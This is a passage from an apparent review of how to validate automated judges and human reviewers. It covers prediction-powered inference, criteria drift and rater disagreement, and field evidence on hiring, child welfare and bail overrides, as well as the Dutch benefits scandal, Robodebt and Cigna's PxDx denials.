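The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the violation rate that people found in their own sample. It then uses the judge's verdicts on many other outputs to adjust for an unusual sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies the method to AI evaluation. A refined version, PPI++, has a simple form here:

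estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the judge in the example, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 other outputs, the best value is about 0.35. Suppose people find violations in 5% of their sample, and the judge flags 9.5% of the sample but only 8% of the other outputs. The sample probably contained more violations than usual by chance, so the estimate falls to 5 + 0.35 × (8 − 9.5), or about 4.5%. If the judge's verdicts were uninformative, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the 5% that people found.

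The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the judge in the example when the true rate is 4% and people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs.

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 |
| Correction formula | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 |

In this case, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, and even PPI++ improves precision only as much as about 360 extra human labels would. For a developer that has already paid for 1,000 labels, the judge may add little to the estimate of how often a rare violation occurs, although it can still help find individual cases.

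The correction formula's advantage is that it works even when the sample contains extra violations or comes from an earlier test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that simple versions of prediction-powered inference can be biased when the sample doesn't represent the outputs being measured.

### People change their criteria as they grade

Both methods assume that the human standard stays fixed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found early evidence that it often changes. They asked nine people who worked with language models to build automated checks for a program that extracted names from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded some outputs as good or bad, and received checks that matched their grades as closely as possible.

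Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants initially rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant sometimes marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call these changes in criteria "criteria drift" and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before grading any outputs.

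A study of nine people doing an easy task cannot show how common this is, but if the standard changes halfway through labelling, the resulting *h* and *f* mix two standards. A developer can reduce the problem by revising the criteria on practice cases, as the psychosis team did, and then labelling a fresh sample. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates part of the discovery of criteria by deriving them from the differences between several attempts at the same task, without human grades.

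Some changes are improvements, because graders notice harms that nobody had anticipated. But the two participants with the proper-noun rule relaxed it after seeing what the model produced. That is acceptable for a matter of taste, but if graders relax a rule against discrimination because the model often breaks it, the measured violation rate will fall without applicants being treated any better.

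### When the human labels are unreliable

One objection is that people are poor judges too. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), agreement between legal experts had a kappa of only 0.34 on how satisfied the parties to a dispute were, and 0.61 on the risk of litigation. The experts in *AIReg-Bench* scored 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two raters, and gave one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

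If experts disagree this much, *h* and *f* depend on whose labels the developer uses. Choosing the judge that agrees most with the majority can then hide a real dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners and models roughly agreed on the ten answers where the grading rules were clear. On contested answers, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and 22 of the models gave scores in or near the majority's range. Three leading models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did (alpha 0.77 against 0.36), but only because they had taken the same side in the dispute.

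Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the problem with validating AI judges to forcing raters to choose one answer. A rater who thinks a joke about accents could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic still has to pick one, and an AI judge with the same doubt may pick the other. In their test with five judges, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. They warn that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats the human label as the truth.

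Letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable makes their disagreement measurable, so a developer can report it. If a strict reading of a rule gives a violation rate of 6% and a lenient reading gives 3%, the developer can publish both figures and explain the difference. Better criteria can also reduce disagreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who used detailed criteria reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.87.

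Reporting how well people agree with each other also gives readers a baseline for the judge, but the comparison has to be fair. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with each other. The researchers attribute this mainly to averaging, which smooths out individual quirks, so the result doesn't show that the judge was better than a person.

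Measuring disagreement cannot reveal mistakes that all the raters share. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat long answers with many references as good ones, whether or not the references were credible. If every rater does this, they will agree with each other, and the automated judge that matches them best will make the same mistake. A developer would need labels from people who check answers differently, such as a librarian who looks up each reference or an employment lawyer who knows how courts have applied the relevant rule.

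## Field data from deployed systems

Someone who labels a chatbot's answers can read all of them, including those the automated judge rejected. Researchers can't check every case this way when an AI helps decide whom to hire, investigate or release on bail. If a court denies a defendant bail, for example, they can't observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

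Human overrides are hard to assess because a decision can determine whether its outcome is ever observed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them (15%) miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also have released 700, including 100 whom the judge detained and whose outcomes are therefore unknown. Of the 600 whom the judge releases and the algorithm would have released too, 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence.

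Nobody knows what the other 100 would have done. If none of them had committed misconduct, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 11.4%, which is lower than the judge's. If all of them had, it would have been 25.7%. If they had behaved like the 600, the rate would have been 13.3%, and the algorithm would still have done better than the judge. But researchers can't safely assume this, because the judge may have had good reasons for detaining those 100 that the algorithm did not take into account, and the researchers are trying to find out whether she did.

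Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring only whom people select, not how those people turn out. They can also study places where chance decided which judge a person got, or which judges saw the algorithm's advice.

### Recruiters and an AI at a Danish job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers counted candidate selections at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy. The data cover 58,765 jobs over 27 months from April 2023. For each job, an AI suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could go through this list before searching or skip it.

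Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a parity ratio: the share of women's available CVs that the AI or the recruiter selected, divided by the same share for men. If recruiters contacted 10 in every 1,000 men and 7 in every 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.70. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Mean parity ratio for women |
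|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list and then searched | 37,070 | 0.85 |

The figure for the AI alone is hypothetical. It covers the AI's top picks for each job, up to the number of people the recruiter contacted.

Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how difficult a job looked and its industry. The gap of 0.04 between the last two rows may therefore come from differences between the jobs. (The article's text gives this gap as 0.063, which does not match its table.) The AI's top picks were also slightly more balanced than usual (0.71) in the jobs where recruiters consulted it.

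A comparison within those 37,070 jobs avoids this problem. The ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top picks, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters chose from the AI's list, and 0.88 for those they found by searching afterwards. The recruiters therefore produced a better balance than the AI would have alone, but it is much less certain that the AI improved the recruiters' balance.

Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from the recruiters. The recruiters may have guessed some candidates' gender from their work history, or they may have valued different qualifications than the AI did. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI had learned a bias from older data, collected when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the recruiters' advantage came partly from the masking, which was a second safeguard, and they might have done worse if they had seen the names. Participants in the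 laboratory experiments on hiring could see or infer gender, nationality or race, and the AI's bias affected their choices.

The parity ratio is also weak evidence of whether anyone broke the law. It compares women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications, so it depends partly on which jobs employers advertise. The ratio varied widely by occupation. Recruiters contacted women at 0.59 times the rate of men among people with electricians' CVs, and at 1.39 times the rate among executives and board members. Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired, but recruiters who contacted a more balanced group got about as many positive replies from candidates as other recruiters did.

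### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care and whether someone would report the child again. It drew on records of earlier reports, criminal justice, public benefits and mental health care. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports with the highest scores.

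For about the first year and a half, a fault made the software treat some of these records as empty, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers noticed bad advice. Using data on 11,802 reports, they recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers often resisted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

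Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They declined to investigate 43% of the families whose scores had wrongly triggered the default, but they also declined to investigate roughly 29% of the families whose scores had correctly triggered it. At those rates, overrides would remove more wrong flags than correct ones only if more than 40% of the flags were wrong.

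That calculation is harsh on the workers, because overriding a correct flag was not necessarily a mistake. The score measured long-term risk from administrative records, but the county also expected workers to consider other information, such as what the caller had just told them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues largely avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using the corrected score as their benchmark, which they could calculate for every family. The study is therefore good evidence that workers can notice when software processes its inputs incorrectly, but weaker evidence that they can find families whom a properly working model scores wrongly. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

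The researchers suggest several reasons for the workers' success, based partly on conversations with county staff. Workers could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who start after the launch may never acquire that skill, a difficulty Bainbridge described in 1983.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared decisions workers had made with the help of an algorithmic tool to a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They reported a gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children of 20 percentage points under the hypothetical policy and 9 points under the workers' decisions.

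Shortly before the team presented the paper, the county sent them a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses in an *Extended Analysis* of the same paper and found slightly smaller gaps.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
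| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The figure of 17.9 depends on the imagined policy. In the original data, the cutoff of 15 produced nearly the largest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, although the workers' gap was smaller than the policy's at every cutoff in that range. The policy would also have investigated more families, covering about 59% of the Black and white children in the corrected data, compared with about 47% for the workers.

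The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%, and the team withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

Missing outcomes are a large part of the difficulty. The team counted an investigation as correct if the county later removed the child from home or someone soon reported the child again. But an investigation makes removal more likely, so the decision to investigate changes the outcome that researchers use to judge it. When the tool and the workers disagreed, nobody could observe what would have happened under the tool's decision. The racial gap is the firmer result because investigation rates don't have this problem.

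Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021. Most of those who discussed the gap said they had reduced it unintentionally, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by the same team. They treated old records as background and did not automatically count them against a family. One worker dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant. Another wanted to screen out a family with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and so was not in danger at home.

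Workers believed that the tool gave overly high scores to families with long histories of contact with public agencies. Since Black families have more such contact on average, giving that history less weight would narrow the racial gap. Some workers also took into account that some callers report Black families too readily. Workers often discussed difficult cases with colleagues, which may have limited the effect of individual prejudices.

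Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower gap is not always fairer, because children in one group may face more danger. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, critics of the tool argue that it gives information collected mostly about poor people too large a role in decisions about families. Workers who can override the score may reduce that effect, but they still see many of the same records.

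### Did the workers correct the tool, or the tool the workers?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical because the county never intended to let the tool decide by itself. Two of the three helped develop the tool. The study compares workers who had the tool with workers before it existed, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

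Before the tool launched, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. That gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. The racial gap in how often the county removed a child from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, although this estimate was marginally significant.

Both teams found a smaller disparity when workers used the tool, Cheng's in comparison with the tool alone and Rittenhouse's in comparison with workers without it. Both findings can be true, since workers with the tool have the smallest gap of the three in the corrected figures above. But in those figures the improvement over workers without the tool is only 0.7 points, far less than 3.3. The teams used data from different years, and Cheng's team counted children while Rittenhouse's counted reports, so how much the tool helps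 is less certain than whether it helps.

The largest change came from limiting workers' discretion. When investigation became the default for the highest-scoring reports, the racial gap in investigation rates for those reports fell by 6.0 percentage points, or 65%. Workers had previously investigated high-scoring Black families more often than white families with similar scores. The default raised both rates and narrowed the gap between them. That improvement lasted, but the gap across all reports fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned.

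Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that children had become less safe. They counted a miss when workers screened out a report and the county removed a child within the next six months. The rate of misses fell by 22% for reports involving white children and by 11% for those involving Black children. This measure covers families the county did not investigate at first, but only if they come to its attention again. The before-and-after comparison could also mislead if something else changed at the same time for only one group of families.

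A randomised trial in another child protection agency does not rely on that assumption. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave workers a risk score for some families and withheld it for others. Access to the score reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries. Hospitals admit injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family, which leaves far fewer outcomes unobserved. The score also narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. However, Black children were only about 4% of those in the system, so this result may not apply to a county like Allegheny.

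When workers in this trial had the score, they investigated fewer of the families it rated as high-risk and more of those it rated as low-risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. An auditor who measured only how often workers agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had failed.

### Bail judges who override a risk score

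The evidence on bail is much less favourable to human discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see two scores for each defendant, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores produce a recommendation, which the judge can override. The law there lets judges consider only these two risks, so the researchers could assess overrides against the goals the law sets for judges.

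A strict judge's released defendants will usually cause less trouble than a lenient judge's, even if the strict judge is no better at recognising risk. The team therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the team estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

This requires knowing how people whom the judge detained would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this by relying on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so all the judges see similar defendants. Suppose that one judge releases 80% of defendants below a certain score, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90%, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a misconduct rate of 12%. Doing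 this with many judges and at many scores let the researchers calculate the misconduct rate that the algorithm's decisions would have produced at each judge's release rate.

The method assumes that the trend continues beyond what the most lenient judges do. Several ways of extending the trend gave similar results. If the researchers had instead assumed only the best and then the worst about detained defendants, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

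One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates. The judges in both groups also had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the less skilled judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

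Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence. This addresses the possible objection that the judges cared about different things, since a judge who worries mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates. However, the study's measure depends on whom the police arrest, so an algorithm could do well on it and still treat a heavily policed group unfairly.

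### Bail trials that assigned the score by chance

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, varied whether a judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a person go without paying. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data from the trial and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gender gap. It had no substantial effect on racial differences.

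A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the judge alone, the judge with the score and the algorithm alone. The team did not know what people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but randomisation solved part of this problem. Because chance decided whether the judge saw the score, about the same share of each group would get into trouble if everyone received a signature bond. Suppose 12 in every 100 arrestees receive a signature bond and get into trouble when the judge has no score, but only 10 do when she has one. The judge with the score must then have imposed cash bail on two more of the people who would have got into trouble. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many such people there are in total.

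No group of arrestees had the algorithm alone make the decision, so the team could not use the same reasoning to evaluate it and could calculate only a range of possible results. They found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge.

This seems to contradict the finding about the mid-Atlantic judges because the two teams asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their comparison did not penalise an algorithm for being too strict. The Dane County team judged the algorithm's actual recommendations, which their first analysis suggested were unnecessarily severe unless a county puts great weight on preventing missed court dates and new offences. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still make better decisions if the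 algorithm recommends cash bail for too many people. The courts, judges and scores also differed.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial of the same assessment in Utah and uses a different solution to the missing outcomes. The researchers had all the information the judges had when they decided, so it is plausible to assume that two defendants with the same information carry the same risk, even if a judge released one and detained the other. The released defendant's behaviour can then stand in for the detained one's. The assumption fails if judges react to something nobody wrote down, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

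Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the literature and concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Cases that could go either way are an exception. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in such cases by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with judges worrying about blame, because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice has an excuse if the release goes wrong.

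### Why overrides helped in some places and hurt in others

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In Denmark and Allegheny County, the clearest benefit of human discretion was a smaller gap between groups. In the mid-Atlantic city, human discretion reduced accuracy. An override can narrow a gap between groups and still be a poor prediction, and Allegheny's accuracy results reversed when the data changed.

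The remaining differences depend more on the reviewers and their working conditions, and probably most on whether reviewers have useful information that the AI lacks. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and could see records that the faulty software had missed. The best bail judges also seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues asked judges what they considered in setting cash bail, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but most made worse decisions because of it.

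Whether a person can catch an algorithm's error also depends on the type of error. A worker can spot a software fault by noticing that the score is low even though the file is full of earlier reports. Most errors in a working bail algorithm leave no such evidence, because a defendant with a low score who later misses court may have looked just like a hundred others who turned up. A judge can improve on the score only by predicting better than the algorithm, which few people can do.

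Giving people more time to review each case probably helps, though none of these researchers varied how much time people had. At Jobindex, the parity ratio for recruiters who did not use the AI rose from 0.69 among the CVs they saw in search results to 0.81 among the people they contacted, whose CVs they had usually read most closely. The ratio also fluctuated from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters have to work faster in busy periods.

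Human overseers got poor feedback on their decisions almost everywhere. Jobindex's recruiters could at least see whether candidates welcomed their messages. Allegheny's hotline workers never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Bail judges may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but they can never find out that someone they detained would have behaved well. These missing outcomes affect the judges as well as the researchers who study them, and the judges learn to be too strict as a result.

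Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which someone had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. This did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

When people who can override a tool are prejudiced, their overrides can discriminate. Albright's earlier research in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from the lenient ones. The racial gap in detention grew after the judges got the tool, even though it gave them the same kind of advice about everyone. In Allegheny, workers' decisions showed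 a racial gap before they had a tool, but once they had one, they used their discretion in a way that offset much of the tool's own racial gap.

These results are a reason not to give every reviewer the same freedom. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to use the kinds of information that the best 10% use, and limiting the discretion of those who do not improve. Allegheny's default for high scores is a mild limit of this kind, since a worker can still depart from it by convincing a supervisor. To go further, a court would have to work out which of its judges make good overrides. That would require assigning cases roughly at random and following up on the people its judges released.

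## Inquiries and audits of organisations that had a person in the loop

The child welfare workers and bail judges in the field studies had information of their own and could overrule the tool. Public inquiries and lawsuits describe organisations whose reviewers had much less to work with, or that had stopped reviewing cases altogether. Three cases, from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, are documented well enough to work out what human review could have caught in each.

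### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to pay some back. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee, explains that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

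A civil servant reviewed each high-scoring application by hand. She knew that the model had selected the file, but had no access to the information behind the score. She might have objected if the screen had shown that the applicant's nationality had raised the score, but without that information she could only look for something wrong in the file. Amnesty's summary of the case does not include how long a review took.

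The rules let her label a parent a fraudster for an error, however small. If a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract or had paid their own contribution late, the authorities could reclaim all the benefits already paid and stop future ones.

Under these rules, the outcome could be discriminatory even if reviewers treated every file alike. Suppose that 10% of parents make a small error, whatever their nationality, and that the model flags 200 of 1,000 foreign parents but only 50 of 1,000 Dutch ones. A reviewer who penalises every error she finds will penalise 20 foreign parents and five Dutch ones. Her records would make the model look unbiased, because she would find errors in 10% of the flagged files in each group.

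The authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected a parent, so some of the harm came before the review. Other harm followed automatically from the reviewer's label. If the reviewer labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new detection methods, which gave them a reason to keep wrong accusations in place.

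The warnings came from outside the tax office. Four government advisory bodies pointed out in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families. The courts were another human check, but DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had upheld judgments against victims. The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the next month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each.

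Those numbers do not measure the harm done by the model and its reviewers. Amnesty stresses that the model was a small part of the scandal. The harsh repayment rules would still have ruined a family if a civil servant had picked its file at random.

### Robodebt: what happened when the check was gone

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, removed the human check. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age explains, the government took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26, a method called income averaging. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

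Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and spends six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began work in 2022, found that the scheme's income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The numbers may differ because some people who received a notice did not end up with an unlawful debt.

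In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, one lawyer summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether a reviewer would have helped depends on the evidence she would have been given. A clerk with the woman's payslips would have noticed the mistake at once, but one who received only the tax figure and the averaged income would have checked the division and approved the debt. The scheme changed the evidence for a debt and the amount of human checking at the same time, so we cannot tell from its results what effect each change had on its own.

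People noticed that the method was unlawful, some of them before the launch. The legal magazine LSJ reports that in January and February 2015, officials at the Department of Social Services told the department developing the scheme that it would need a change in the law. The commission found that the proposal that later reached the cabinet was misleading. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging on appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these decisions and several official inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

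The officials and tribunal members were good at detecting the problem, but they lacked the power to stop the method. Each successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the software went on raising others. When a method is unlawful, checking its outputs one at a time is a slow and expensive remedy, and giving a lawyer the power to block the launch is more effective than adding clerks to check individual cases.

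The Robodebt commission called for a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and a plain-language explanation of how they work. It also wanted the government to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could look for faults in the method. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's view that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre".

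### Cigna: doctors who signed in batches

Cigna, a large American health insurer, kept doctors as reviewers in its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process. The process compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair is on Cigna's list of accepted matches, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If not, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors, who can refuse payment on the grounds that the treatment was not medically necessary.

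ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023, using internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

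Cigna disputes much of this account. It says in a fact sheet that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna also says that nobody goes without care because the check takes place after treatment, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. A batch of 50 would take one minute at 1.2 seconds per claim.

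In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list does not include the patient's medical records, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

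The missing patient records may matter more than the short time spent on each claim. A doctor who compares the codes again will get the same answer as the software. A denial is likely to be wrong if the patient's own doctor entered the wrong code, or if the patient had a good reason for the test that the list does not cover. The reviewer could discover either only by looking at the patient's history, so even a full minute per claim would have helped little without it.

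More time and more records do not guarantee a better review either. ProPublica reports that Cigna denied a physician, Nick van Terheyden, coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged.

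### What the Cigna lawsuit has and has not settled

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement, but the court rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also held that the complaint described a breach of a California law that allows only licensed professionals to issue denials based on medical necessity, since the complaint alleged that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm at all.

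The ruling shows how a judge might treat a signature without a review, which is similar to how the Amsterdam court treated Uber's two reviewers. It does not confirm the 1.2-second figure, because a court at this stage has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true.

The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Cigna also supplied evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem, because insurers may deny that an algorithm handled a claim and patients struggle to prove otherwise.

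In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI system, as was Robodebt, so both cases are better evidence about human sign-off than about AI.

The case is still far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court in October 2026 to let them represent other patients, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. Neither the filings nor ProPublica's report establishes how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If nearly all were right, the doctors' signatures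 added little, but careful reviews would also have changed few decisions.

### Failures get inquiries and quiet successes do not

These cases do not show that human review usually fails, because governments do not set up royal commissions when a clerk notices a wrong score and corrects it. The Allegheny County workers who resisted faulty scores are known only because researchers studied the software fault.

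The same problem affects explanations of why review fails. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 agencies have staff who review an algorithm's decisions, and ten of these agencies cause a scandal. Inquiries find that reviewers were rushed in all ten, but the inquiry reports do not show how many of the other 990 agencies also had rushed reviewers. If 90 of them did, then one in ten agencies with rushed reviewers failed and none of the rest did, which would be a strong argument for giving reviewers more time. If all 990 did, lack of time would not explain why only these ten failed.

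Known scandals can also understate failure, because someone who pays a $350 bill without complaint never becomes part of the evidence. Van Terheyden discovered how Cigna had handled his claim because he was a physician, was suspicious of the letter and kept appealing.

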